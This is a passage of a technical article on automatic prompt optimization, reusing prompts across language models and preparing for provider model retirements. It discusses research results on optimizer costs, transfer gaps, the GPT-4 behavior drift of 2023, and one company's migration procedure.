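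Chen also shows that the choice of validation items matters. On competition math with Qwen3-8B, a search that used the first 15 items produced a prompt that scored 46.0% on the test, slightly below the original prompt's 47.3%. With 15 randomly chosen items, the search produced a prompt that scored 55.3%. Acme's topic sorter could have this problem if its validation messages all came from one week when many customers asked about scooters.

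More typical runs keep part of their validation gain on new tasks. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, tested their own optimizer on five benchmarks. Scores rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on the test, although three of the 12 runs that improved on validation got worse on the test. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a search that used only 24 validation tasks and raised the score from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 tasks about new topics. The gain was smaller than on validation but clearly real.

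### What a run costs

The search itself is often cheap. Chen measured an average of $11.34 per run for GEPA and $10.84 for MIPROv2 on GPT-4.1 Mini, including the final test. Zhang and colleagues roughly estimate $1,000 to $5,000 for DSPy, though larger programs and more expensive models would narrow the difference. Time can be a bigger constraint for a team that runs models on its own computers. Giummarra and colleagues' searches took 6 to 40 hours.

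A simpler search may be enough. Chen's control method shows a model a few random training examples, asks it for a prompt, repeats this many times and keeps the prompt with the best validation score. It doesn't analyze failures or revise earlier candidates. On GPT-4.1 Mini, it matched GEPA's average of 61.1% over six benchmarks, at $7.70 per run. GEPA led by 6 points on multi-step questions, while the simple search did better on instruction following and privacy. However, Chen replaced a weak first run on one benchmark with a much longer one, and the average would otherwise have been 1.5 points lower.

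Programs with several steps may not need their prompts optimized jointly either. Zhang and colleagues tested every pairing of ten prompts for the first step with ten for the second, on three tasks and two models. They found no significant evidence that the best prompt for one step depended on the prompt for the other. They ran each pairing on only 30 examples, so they could have missed a small effect, but a team could reasonably start by optimizing only the weakest step.

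Labeling data for an automatic optimizer usually takes more work than running its search. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), a study of people who write prompts for labeling data, applied DSPy's optimizers to its participants' work and suggests that the participants had too few correct labels for the optimizers to work well. Someone who carefully edits prompts by hand also needs labeled tests, but usually fewer.

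Reviewing the finished prompt takes time as well. SkillOpt's instructions for math included a fact about regular octahedrons that evidently came from one training problem. A reviewer has to decide whether to keep such a line but can't ask its author why it's there. Moving the prompt to other software can also add work. According to *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?* (2025), a prompt may perform worse outside DSPy because it relies on how DSPy makes its calls.

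### Break-even for one prompt

A longer prompt also costs more every time the software uses it. In Chen's tests, the optimized prompts had between about 1,000 and 2,300 tokens with GEPA and between 750 and 2,900 with MIPROv2. Let $L$ be the number of extra tokens, $n$ the number of calls a month and $p$ the price in dollars per million input tokens. The extra monthly cost is

$$c = \frac{L \cdot n \cdot p}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

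If optimization saves $S$ dollars at the start, the extra cost uses up that saving after $S/c$ months. For Acme's topic sorter, assume the following:

- The optimized prompt is 2,000 tokens longer than a hand-tuned one and equally accurate.
- The sorter handles 100,000 messages a month at $2 per million input tokens.
- Tuning by hand would take 20 hours at $60 an hour.
- Optimization takes seven hours of work, five to label extra examples and two to review the result, plus $10 for the run.

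Optimization saves 13 hours of work, worth $780, or $770 after paying for the run. But the longer prompt adds 200 million tokens a month. At $2 per million tokens, they cost $400 a month, which cancels the saving in less than two months. At $0.20 per million, the price that Lesort and colleagues list for GPT-5.6 Luna, they cost $40 a month, which cancels the saving in 19 months. It also takes 19 months at the $2 price if the sorter handles only 10,000 messages a month.

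A small difference in accuracy can easily outweigh these sums. If the optimized prompt is one percentage point more accurate, it sorts 1,000 more messages correctly each month. If each error costs $0.50 of an employee's time, that saves $500 a month, more than the extra tokens cost even at the higher price. If the optimized prompt is a point less accurate, it loses the same amount, so the estimate is only useful with test scores for both prompts.

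A longer prompt can also lower the total cost by shortening the replies. On MATH-500 with Qwen, GEPA's prompt increased the input from about 163 tokens to 1,414 but cut the output from about 1,219 tokens to 839. Total tokens per reply rose by 63%, but if output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens, each reply would be about 5% cheaper. Acme's topic sorter replies with one or two words, so shortening its replies would save almost nothing.

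### Signs that a run has failed

The clearest sign that optimization hasn't helped is that the optimizer returns the original prompt, as happened in 21 of the 141 chess runs. This wastes the run but does no other harm. The original prompt may already have been good, or the search may have been too weak. On Claude Haiku 4.5, COPRO never found a better prompt, while GEPA found some that scored slightly higher on average. A short search with a different optimizer is a quick way to check before giving up.

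Optimization has also failed if the new prompt scores higher than the old one on the validation set but no higher on the test set, because Acme would be paying for a longer prompt that works no better. The team can check for this by scoring both prompts on the same unused items.

The average can also hide new errors. In one of Mitra and Mahmud's runs on a legal task, the new prompt corrected eight of 49 test answers but made nine others wrong, so the number of correct answers fell by only one even though 17 had changed. As with flips between layouts, some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs, but the nine new errors are the ones to read first.

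The hardest failures to notice involve requirements that the metric doesn't measure. Flash Lite solved more chess puzzles with its optimized prompt, but in the games its illegal or unreadable moves rose from five in 278 attempts to ten in 267. These numbers are small, so the increase could be chance. For Eva, a similar change might mean more correct answers about policies but also more improper promises. Acme should run all its requirement tests on both prompts before it switches.

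## Reusing a prompt on a different model

Suppose Acme spent weeks tuning a prompt for its topic sorter and now wants to reuse it on a cheaper model. The team needs to know whether the old prompt still beats a plain prompt on the new model, which would mean the earlier tuning still helps. It also needs to know whether the old prompt does as well as the best prompt for the new model, which would mean tuning again wouldn't improve results. A prompt can easily beat a plain one and still fall far short of the best, but many results on prompt transfer cover only one of these comparisons.

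### The transfer gap

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, measure the shortfall from the best prompt. They call the model that a prompt was tuned for the source model and the model that will now run it the target model. Let $A(M, p)$ be model $M$'s score with prompt $p$, let $p_s^*$ and $p_t^*$ be the best prompts for the source and target models, and let $p_0$ be a plain prompt. The transfer gap is

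$$\Delta = A(M_t, p_s^*) - A(M_t, p_t^*),$$

while the benefit that the old prompt keeps is

$$B = A(M_t, p_s^*) - A(M_t, p_0).$$

If the target model scores 70% with the plain prompt, 75% with the old prompt and 85% with its own best prompt, the old prompt still gives a benefit of 5 points over the plain one and has a transfer gap of −10 points.

Wang and colleagues work at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and at Accenture, a consulting company that builds AI systems for clients. Their main illustration uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. OpenAI's o3 solved 92.27% of them with GPT-4o's prompt and 98.37% with its own best prompt, a gap of 6.1 points, equivalent to ten problems. Llama-3.1-70B solved 68.70% with GPT-5's prompt and 79.47% with its own best, a gap of 10.8 points, or about 18 problems.

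GPT-5 scored 99.39% with its own prompt, so moving that prompt to Llama lowered the score by almost 31 points. About 20 of those points come from the difference between the two models, since even Llama's best prompt reached only 79.47%. A team that compares only the scores before and after a switch would wrongly attribute the whole drop to the prompt.

The gap also depends on which model the prompt comes from and which model reuses it. Llama's best prompt lowered GPT-5's score by only 2.4 points, or four problems. GPT-4o's prompt lowered the score of o4-mini, a cheaper relative of o3, by 0.4 points, less than one problem.

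### How good the "best" prompts are

The "best" prompt is the best one a search found. Wang and colleagues used their own optimizer, in which a model (here GPT-5) reads the results and rewrites the prompt, as in GEPA. For the HumanEval comparison, the search used 50 questions, which apparently came from HumanEval because the optimizer scored candidates with the benchmark's own metric. If so, the search used almost a third of the test questions, and some of the ten extra problems o3 solved could be among them. Memorization probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because a search with only five questions also produced substantial gains on o3 and Llama.

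The search can also miss better prompts. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, o4-mini scored 47.88% with the prompt the search had chosen as best and 58.79% with one that Wang and colleagues had adapted from GPT-4o's prompt. So the measured gap could be too large because the search used test questions, or too small because it missed the best prompt.

It is also not certain which prompts the headline figures compare. Llama's reported score is 68.70% with GPT-5's prompt, with GPT-4o's prompt and with the task's default prompt. Three different prompts are unlikely to produce the same score to two decimal places. The 92.27% for o3 raises a similar doubt, because Wang and colleagues say that GPT-4o's prompt in this test can also be viewed as a default prompt. Both gaps may therefore be between an untuned prompt and a tuned one. If so, they show how much o3 and Llama gain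 from tuning, but not how much performance drops when a prompt tuned for one model is used on another.

### Translating a prompt

PromptBridge is also a method for closing the gap. It is meant for a team that has many prompts to move and doesn't want to run a new search for each. It has three steps:

1. Tune prompts for both models on a set of practice tasks. Wang and colleagues used 54 coding tasks, which gave them 54 pairs of prompts.
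2. Show the pairs to a strong model, GPT-5 in the main tests, and ask it to summarize how the target model's prompts differ from the source model's.
3. Give a strong model this summary and an old prompt for a new task, and ask it to rewrite the prompt for the target model.

The third step needs no test data for the new task. The first step takes much more work, since 54 tasks on two models require 108 searches. A team moving only one prompt would do better to run a single search on the new model.

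Wang and colleagues also tested a much simpler alternative, in which they gave GPT-5 the old prompt and the target model's name and asked for an improved version. The table shows the average score over five coding benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the source model.

| Target model | Old prompt | Simple rewrite | PromptBridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 63.5 | 62.7 | 69.0 |
| o4-mini | 65.1 | 67.8 | 70.7 |
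| Llama-3.1-70B | 37.2 | 40.6 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.6 | 38.9 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.5 | 30.2 | 29.8 |
| Gemma3-27B | 44.1 | 44.8 | 45.0 |

PromptBridge beat the old prompt on all six models, by 4.5 points on average. The simple rewrite, which used no practice tasks, gained about half as much, 2.3 points. PromptBridge's largest advantage over the simple rewrite was on o3, and most of that came from CodeContests, where PromptBridge scored 56.4% and the simple rewrite 31.9%. PromptBridge was best prepared for CodeContests, because 24 of its 54 practice tasks came from that benchmark's training questions. On the other four benchmarks, it led the simple rewrite on o3 by an average of 1.8 points.

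Part of the gain may also come from prompts that are better for any model, rather than better matched to the target model. The translated prompt for o3 includes instructions to use the exact function names in the problem, return only code, and handle empty inputs and ties. Any of these could help GPT-4o as well.

The strength of the rewriting model matters a great deal. When GPT-5 wrote both the summary and the new prompts for Llama-3.1-70B, the average on two of the benchmarks rose from 45.0% with unchanged prompts to 52.2%. When the smaller Qwen3-32B did both jobs, the average fell to 36.9%. Showing GPT-5 one or five pairs of prompts, without a summary of the differences, was also unreliable. With five pairs, Llama's score on CodeContests dropped from 20.2% to 3.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rewriting model copied details of particular tasks.

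Even with GPT-5, a translated prompt can do worse than the original. In one test, four copies of GPT-4o shared the work on HumanEval, and the researchers replaced only the copy that writes the plan with Llama-3.1-70B. The original prompt scored 92.1% and the translated one 87.2%.

### Old prompts against plain ones

Wang and colleagues report the target model's scores on two benchmarks with a default prompt, a prompt tuned for the source model and a translated prompt. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix 500 problems in real software. In TravelPlanner, it has to write 180 travel plans that each meet a list of conditions. The table gives the number of tasks solved, calculated from the reported percentages.

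| Benchmark and target model | Default prompt | Source model's tuned prompt | Translated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, o3 | 160 | 167 | 230 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Llama-3.1-70B | 33 | 38 | 44 |
| TravelPlanner, o3 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| TravelPlanner, Llama-3.1-70B | 1 | 3 | 6 |

On SWE-bench Verified, o3 solved 32.0% of the tasks with the default prompt, 33.4% with the one tuned for o4-mini and 46.0% with the translated version. Compared with a plain prompt, the old one looks slightly useful, although seven tasks out of 500 could easily be chance. Compared with the translated prompt, it falls short by 12.6 points, and the transfer gap must be at least that large if the scores are accurate. A team that tested only the old and default prompts would probably have kept the old one and missed a far larger gain. (The paper gives the improvement from 33.4% to 46.0% as 27.39%, but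 by its own formula it is 37.7%.)

The TravelPlanner counts are too small to show much about transfer, but the drop in delivered plans is a useful warning. With the prompt tuned for GPT-4o, o3 produced six acceptable plans instead of three, but the share of requests for which it delivered any plan fell from 93% to 53%. With the translated prompt, it always delivered a plan. For a product like Eva, failing to answer almost half of all customers would matter much more than a few extra perfect answers.

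In a broader test, a chess study by Lesort and colleagues at imec AI.labs, part of a nonprofit research institute in Belgium, reused prompts across eight models. For seven of the models, the researchers took the highest-scoring optimized prompt and ran it unchanged on each of the other seven. They had no optimized prompt to reuse from the eighth, GPT-5.6 Luna, because its selected prompt was the original one. Of the 49 combinations, 31 scored higher than with the one-sentence starting prompt, 16 scored lower and two scored the same.

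One prompt accounts for much of this success. The prompt for Jev 1.13, one of the weakest models, helped all seven others, by 0.18 to 3.10 percentage points (one to 17 of the 559 puzzles). Without it, the tally is 24 gains and 16 losses. Jev's prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, above the 16.3% average that DeepSeek reached with its own best optimizer. The transfer gap is positive by this measure, which again shows that the "best" prompt was only the best one found. The prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had improved its own model more than any other prompt had, but it made five of the seven other models worse, so a large gain on the source model is a poor reason to expect a gain on the target.

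These gains are probably slightly too high, because Lesort and colleagues chose each prompt by its score on the same puzzles they then used to test transfer. Their significance tests were again unadjusted and could detect only improvements, so the tally of gains and losses is more informative than any single result.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test at Meta, which develops the Llama models, and found a small average loss in accuracy. They used GEPA to tune a system prompt for each of 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, then ran each prompt on the other ten. The task was ANLI, in which a model decides whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy was on average 1.4% lower than with the baseline system prompt, or about six fewer correct answers on the 400 test items if the figure is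 in percentage points.

More answers changed than the small average suggests. On average, 90.4% of a model's answers were the same with a borrowed prompt as with the baseline, so about 38 of the 400 changed. Some changes fixed errors and others introduced them, as also happens when someone rewords a prompt for a single model.

Neither study compares its prompts with carefully handwritten ones. Both also use tasks with short answers that are either right or wrong, so their results can't show whether a prompt that makes Eva polite and careful on one model would do the same on another.

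### Different reactions to the same prompt

Chlenski and colleagues also have evidence on why prompts transfer poorly. They took ten system prompts from a GEPA search on GPT-4.1 and gave them to all 11 models. For each test item, they measured how much a new prompt shifted a model's log odds between answers, then checked whether other models shifted in the same way. On average, one model's shifts accounted for only about 9% of the variation in another's ($r^2 = 0.092$).

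Agreement was just as low between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, at 0.095, even though their log odds under the same prompt were very similar, with an $r^2$ of 0.84. So two models can give much the same answers to a prompt and still respond differently to an edit. A team maintaining a prompt can't test an edit on one model and assume it will have the same effect on another.

The figures are uncertain because providers of hosted models often don't report the probability of every answer, so the researchers had to fill in the missing values. The method also measures only how a model responds to a change of system prompt on one task.

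The researchers also asked whether a borrowed prompt makes the target model behave more like the source model. It seemed to for most of the models, with the strongest correlation (0.71) for Qwen2.5-14B, but Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o showed no such effect. Part of the positive correlation comes from how it was calculated. It compares the distance between the two models' original scores with the change in the target model's score, and both calculations subtract the target's original score, so some positive correlation would appear even if the prompt carried over nothing from the source model.

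### Which parts of a prompt travel

A prompt can be adapted to a different model by changing only part of it. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, divides a prompt into statements of meaning, which define the task and what counts as a correct answer, and parts that depend on the model, such as the output structure and the provider's formatting conventions. Its automated method keeps the statements of meaning fixed and searches only over variations of the other parts. It rejects any candidate whose output the software can't read or that breaks a policy, and it penalizes prompts whose output varies between runs.

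According to the abstract, statements of meaning transferred reliably across several model families, while output schemas (exact specifications of the fields that a reply must contain) and provider-specific formatting needed adapting. The test data contained 128,000 labeled examples of text and images. The translated prompts matched those of human experts and reduced "manual iteration" by 97%. That figure is difficult to interpret because the abstract doesn't state whose data this was, how the authors counted iterations or how long the automated search took. Going from 100 manual edits to three would be a 97% reduction, but setting up the tool and its tests could still take longer than making the 100 edits.

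The division itself is plausible and fits other evidence. Different chat models need different control tokens, and in the FormatSpread experiments a format's performance on one model poorly predicted its performance on another. Wang and colleagues point out that Llama 3 has a special message role for tool calls that GPT models lack. In the chess study, all the models that answered in text got the same starting instruction and a list of legal moves, yet the share of illegal moves ranged from 0.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 9.0% for Muse Spark 1.2. Lesort and colleagues suspect that bad formatting caused some of the illegal moves.

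The content of the chess prompts may also help explain why Jev's transferred so well. Jev picks a move from a list of legal ones, so its prompt search never produced an illegal or unreadable answer, and whatever the optimizer added was more likely to be about chess itself. Flash Lite's best prompts averaged about 78% examples and 22% chess advice. Examples selected because they suit one model may hurt another's performance. BootstrapFewShot's examples even hurt the performance of GPT-5.6 Luna, the model the optimizer had used to select them. But the study didn't transfer examples and instructions separately, so this explanation is untested.

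Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, looked inside a few-shot example to see which parts a model needs. They work at the universities of Houston and Sydney. Their program borrows a technique called delta debugging, which programmers use to find the smallest input that still causes a bug:

1. Cut the example into pieces.
2. Try a smaller version, with some of the pieces removed.
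3. Keep the smaller version if the model still produces the same result, and otherwise put the pieces back.
4. When nothing more can go, cut the remainder into smaller pieces and repeat until no single piece is removable.

The task was to turn requests for Python code into logical formulas. Across six open models, each tested at two levels of randomness, the program removed an average of 65.3% of the example's 1,749 characters. The models mostly needed labels, statements of conditions and formulas, and much of the explanatory prose was unnecessary.

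The share of text the program could remove ranged from 38.4% for Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3% for Llama-3.3-70B. Some models produced shortened examples that also worked on other models, and some could use shortened examples from most of the others. But a shortened example didn't work on every model, so it's best to keep the full version, since trimming a prompt on one model may remove text that another needs. The experiment covered only one long example, and the program judged each cut on only two test inputs, so some of the text it removed could matter on other inputs even for the same model.

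This suggests that Eva should first copy the policies, office hours and rules to the new model, then test whether the plain-text instruction, the sample replies and anything the old model's optimizer added each still help. None of the studies tested transfer on a prompt like Eva's, and even a clearly stated rule could have a different effect on a model with different default behavior.

### Testing three prompts on the same items

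The team can answer both of its questions by testing the old prompt, a plain prompt and an adapted prompt together. Here is one way to do it:

1. Convert the parts that the new model requires, such as its message format and its way of requesting structured output. Then send a few dozen inputs to check that the software can read the replies. Otherwise all three prompts may fail for a reason unrelated to their content.
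2. Write the plain prompt. It should contain the task, the facts, the requirements and the output format, but no examples or special wording added for the old model. A version of Eva without the office hours would be incomplete, not plain.
3. Write the adapted prompt. The team can ask a strong model to rewrite the old prompt for the new one and show it some failures, or run a short search on the new model. Either way, it should use separate development items.
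4. Run all three prompts on the same held-out items, with the same settings and the same scorer, and save the replies.
5. Compare the prompts in pairs by counting the items that only one of them gets right.

Suppose the topic sorter gets these results on 400 messages with the new model:

| Prompt | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 320 | 80.0% |
| Plain | 326 | 81.5% |
| Adapted | 348 | 87.0% |

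The model gets 25 messages right only with the old prompt and 31 right only with the plain one. McNemar's test gives $(31-25)^2/56 \approx 0.64$, and equally good prompts would produce a difference at least this large about 42% of the time. The old tuning therefore shows no benefit on this model. The adapted prompt does better than the plain one on 36 messages and worse on 14, which gives $(36-14)^2/50 = 9.68$. Equally good prompts would produce a difference at least that large only about 0.2% of the time.

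The old prompt also scores 7 points below the adapted one, so the transfer gap on these messages is at least 7 points, and it could be larger because a better prompt may exist. If the team had tested only the old and plain prompts, it might have concluded that the new model is worse at sorting messages.

In this example, Acme should use the adapted prompt. If the plain and adapted prompts had tied, the plain one would be better because it's usually shorter and easier to maintain. If the old prompt had beaten the plain one and matched the adapted one, the team could keep the old prompt and avoid maintaining a second version. The team should also run the old prompt on the old model with the same 400 messages. If the old model gets 95% right, the new one may be too weak for the job even with the adapted prompt, or the team may need to search longer for a better prompt.

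A team that runs both models at once, perhaps with one as a backup, has to decide whether to maintain two prompts. It can test each prompt on both models and compare each prompt's lower score. A prompt that scores 86% on one model and 85% on the other may be more useful than one that scores 90% and 78%, because the team could use it for both models and keep only one prompt up to date.

The fall in delivered travel plans shows that a borrowed prompt can improve one measure while making another much worse. The team should therefore also run all the requirement tests on each prompt for Eva and record how often Eva gives no usable answer.

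## Upgrading the model under a deployed application

A team that moves a prompt to a cheaper model can take its time, but when a provider retires the model behind a live application, the provider sets the date, and the team has to prepare while customers keep writing in. The replacement usually comes from the same provider and often has a similar name, so the team may be tempted to change the model name in the code without revising the prompt.

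### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, showed how much a model's behavior can change between versions. They sent identical prompts to OpenAI's March 2023 and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The table gives some of the GPT-4 results.

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number, correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
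| Code that passed its tests exactly as written | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Opinion survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Sensitive questions answered | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Medical exam, correct | 86.6% | 82.1% |
| Multi-step questions, exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |

A model is not supposed to answer the sensitive questions, so the lower figure there is an improvement. GPT-3.5 often changed in the opposite direction. For example, its score on prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Random variation explains little of these changes. GPT-3.5's March and June snapshots gave different answers to 27% of the opinion questions, but when each snapshot answered the survey twice, only 2.8% (March) and 7.0% (June) of its answers differed.

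The prime number prompt included the instruction to think step by step. In March, GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, and its replies averaged 638 characters. In June, they averaged about four characters, because it usually answered only yes or no. Removing the instruction lowered accuracy by 24 points in March, to 59.6%, and made almost no difference in June.

The paper's first version tested only prime numbers, and Business Insider reported that GPT-4's accuracy had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March snapshot almost always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot almost always guessed "composite", without really checking for factors. They argued that the model's behavior (what it does with the prompt it gets) had changed, but not its capability (what it can do with the right prompt).

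Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, which produced the 84.0% and 51.1% in the table. The March snapshot correctly classified 98% of the primes and 70% of the composites, while the June snapshot correctly classified 2% of the primes and almost 100% of the composites. These results don't show that the March snapshot could test for primes. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, Chen's team included composites with a factor below 30, and about two-thirds of the composites in the Chen team's range end in an even digit or a 5. A model that checked only the last digit and otherwise answered "prime" would score almost 84% overall.

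The code result has a similar explanation. In June, GPT-4 put Markdown markers around its code, although the prompt asked for only code, and the markers stopped it from running. After the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed their tests, compared with 52% in March. An application that ran the replies directly would have failed nine times out of ten, but one that already removed such markers would have worked better than before.

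Zou, who co-wrote the paper, told Scientific American that it is very hard to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general. For upkeep, whether a model has lost a capability or only changed its behavior matters mainly because the repairs differ. A few lines of code can remove Markdown markers, and a new prompt may bring back the reasoning, but a lost capability requires a different model. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a change in behavior can break a product as badly as a loss of capability.

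### Snapshots, aliases and retirement dates

Both snapshots had their own names, so a developer who preferred the March version could keep using it until OpenAI retired it. Many developers instead use an alias, an undated name such as `gpt-4` or `gpt-5` that the provider points to a snapshot. If the provider later points the alias to a newer snapshot, the application runs on a different model without any change to its code. An alias can also point to one member of a model family. For example, `gpt-5.6` points to GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol* advises anyone who tests through that alias to record the model name returned with each response.

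An alias doesn't protect an application from model retirement either. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone asked whether the alias `gpt-5-mini` would keep working after its August 2025 snapshot shut down. OpenAI lists December 11, 2026 as the shutdown date for both.

OpenAI calls a model deprecated once it has announced a shutdown date. Developers can still use a deprecated model until that date, but afterwards the standard interface rejects every request. The minimum notice depends on the type of model:

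- Generally available models get at least six months.
- Specialized variants, such as those for coding or deep research, and image generation models get at least three months.
- Preview models may get as little as two weeks.

OpenAI may shorten these periods for safety or compliance reasons. It announced the retirement of GPT-5's August 2025 snapshot on June 11, 2026, exactly six months before the shutdown. But it announced the retirement of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on October 14, 2026, only three months before their shutdown on January 14, 2027. OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter notice in its list of retirements. A team should therefore plan around the dates in the list. For some models, a script can also read the date from the `shutdown_date` field.

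The recommended replacement can change during the notice period. The table quoted in the forum thread recommended replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5, but by November OpenAI's list recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. A team that started early might have finished testing GPT-5.5 before the recommendation changed. It could still use GPT-5.5, but it would probably have to upgrade again sooner than if it had moved to GPT-6.1 Sol.

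Other parts of the system have end dates too. Fine-tuned models shut down along with their base models, so fine-tuning doesn't avoid an upgrade. OpenAI's hosted evaluation tool is already read-only and closes on November 30, 2026, so a team that kept its test cases there has to move them before it can test anything else. ChatGPT follows a separate schedule: OpenAI (2026) gave ChatGPT users about two weeks' notice, from January 29 to February 13, that GPT-4o would leave the app, while developers kept access to it. A team that tries out prompts in ChatGPT may therefore lose a model there long before its application does.

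### Two forced upgrades at Tursio

In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe what such dates meant for their company, Tursio, which sells a search application that turns business questions into database operations such as filtering, grouping and sorting. More than 100 installations handle thousands of questions a day, and each question triggers an average of 33 model calls.

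Tursio built the application on GPT-4-32k in 2023. In June 2024, OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would retire that model, as OpenAI's *Deprecations* confirms. Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview, but in April 2025 OpenAI gave only three months' notice that it would shut down that model too. Tursio then moved to GPT-4.1.

The old prompts passed every regression test on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Even one failing test stopped the automated process that checks and releases the company's software. These small drops could come from very rare errors in single calls. If a test covers a whole question and calls fail independently, one bad call in about 1,600 is enough to make 2% of the questions fail.

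Both new models missed things that the old one had inferred. They left out sorting or grouping, invented column names, and treated a column called TIMES_LATE, which counts late payments or something similar, as a measure of time. GPT-4.1 often failed to sort by date when a question asked for a trend "over time". GPT-4.5-preview also had problems with output format, including messages such as "could not find" that Tursio's software couldn't parse.

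Tripathi and colleagues attribute much of this to GPT-4.1's training, citing OpenAI's advice that the model follows explicit instructions more closely and infers implicit rules less strongly. This fits the earlier finding that requirements missing from a prompt are more likely to regress when the model changes.

Their old prompt for extracting filters gave three short instructions and some examples. The new one specifies the exact form of the output and adds eight rules, including what to return when a question contains no filter. One rule requires the model to infer columns that the question only implies, which GPT-4-32k had apparently done without being told to. Some of the prompts grew from a few lines to a page. With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed 100% of the tests.

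That 100% is weaker evidence than it seems, because Tursio keeps editing the failing prompts until every test passes. The old prompts probably reached 100% on GPT-4-32k in a similar way, which would have put any other model at a disadvantage. The paper doesn't report the number of regression tests or a score on questions that weren't used during the repair. It also doesn't report how the new prompts did on the two older models, so the new prompts may simply be clearer rather than suited to GPT-4.1 in particular.

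Tursio concluded that its regression tests covered current use but couldn't show whether the application was ready for a new model, so it built a second set of 110 questions from customers' workloads. The easy questions combine common database operations. The moderate ones reword them or come from past failures, and the hard ones leave a column, filter or sort order implicit, because those had failed when the model changed. The procedure is as follows:

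1. Run the 110 questions on the new model.
2. Update the prompts behind the failures, using the provider's prompting guide.
3. Repeat until all the questions pass.
4. Run the regression tests, and if any fail, add similar questions to the set and start again.

The first migration took a couple of months, and Tripathi and colleagues say that the procedure reduces this to a couple of weeks. This is one company's account of its own product, and the comparison has no control. The second migration would probably have been faster even without the 110 questions, because the team had more experience and many of the failures on the two new models were the same. People also still have to check the questions, and few of them combine several database tables. The time saved still matters, because two months would use up most of the notice that GPT-4.1's users now have.

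### What OpenAI and Anthropic advise

Tursio's lesson was to write longer, more explicit prompts. A year later, OpenAI was recommending shorter ones. Its advice on how to begin an upgrade has also varied:

| Guide | Advice |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.4* | Replace the model's name first and change as little as possible. |
| OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* | Treat GPT-5.5 as a new model family and start with the smallest prompt that still meets the product's requirements. |
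| OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.5* | In some migrations, replace the name, keep the reasoning setting and make only the smallest prompt edits. |
| OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol* | Avoid a "blind model-string replacement", preserve the old behavior, and edit prompts only to fix measured failures. |

The two GPT-5.5 guides give conflicting advice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* argues for starting afresh because older prompts often spell out steps that older models needed, but that can add noise or make answers mechanical on GPT-5.5. The argument for small edits is that after a complete rewrite, nobody can tell which change caused a new failure. To choose between these approaches, a team can run the old prompt and a plain one on the same items, as when it moves a prompt to a different model family, and repair whichever does better.

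To support its preference for shorter prompts, OpenAI reports in *Using GPT-5.6* that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and used 41–66% fewer tokens in a sample of its internal coding-agent tests. It calls these ranges directional and tells developers to check them on their own tasks. Coding agents often have very long prompts with many tool descriptions, so there is less to cut from a one-page prompt like Eva's.

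Newer models don't always need less instruction, either. In 2025, Anthropic told developers moving to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to update their prompts because the model was more concise and required explicit direction. The right prompt length depends on the model, and an instruction needed after one upgrade may be unnecessary after the next.

Some upgrades change which model answers certain requests. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 has safety classifiers for cybersecurity, and a developer can have Claude Opus 4.8 answer the requests that the classifiers refuse. An application that uses this option runs its prompt on two models, so the team has to test the prompt on both.

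Several of OpenAI's upgrade guides are written for coding agents, which can carry out a migration themselves. Willison (2026), a software developer, noted that a single command in OpenAI's Codex starts the move to GPT-5.5, and that the guide the agent follows includes instructions for rewriting prompts. In the GPT-5.6 guide, OpenAI tells the agent not to delete required behavior to make a test pass, and not to call a migration complete merely because the model names have changed. A person should still review the agent's edits, as they should an optimizer's edits.

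### Running the old prompt on the new model

Suppose Eva runs on GPT-4.1 and Acme learns on October 14 that the model will shut down on January 14, 92 days later. The team should first make sure the application uses the dated name, `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`, so that the model doesn't change during testing. It should then save everything that affects Eva's replies as one version, including the prompt, the model's name, the request settings and the code that reads the output.

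The model's name may appear in more places than the team expects. OpenAI suggests searching configuration files, backup routes, price tables and tests as well as the code that calls the model. Acme might find that GPT-4.1 also serves as the LLM judge for Eva's tests, in which case the judge would need replacing by the same date. The team should replace the judge first and rescore its saved replies with the new one, as it should after any change of judge.

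The team also needs enough test cases before it receives notice that a model will be retired. The best source is real conversations with personal details removed. Tursio's three levels are a good guide for choosing among them, especially the questions that depend on something the prompt doesn't state.

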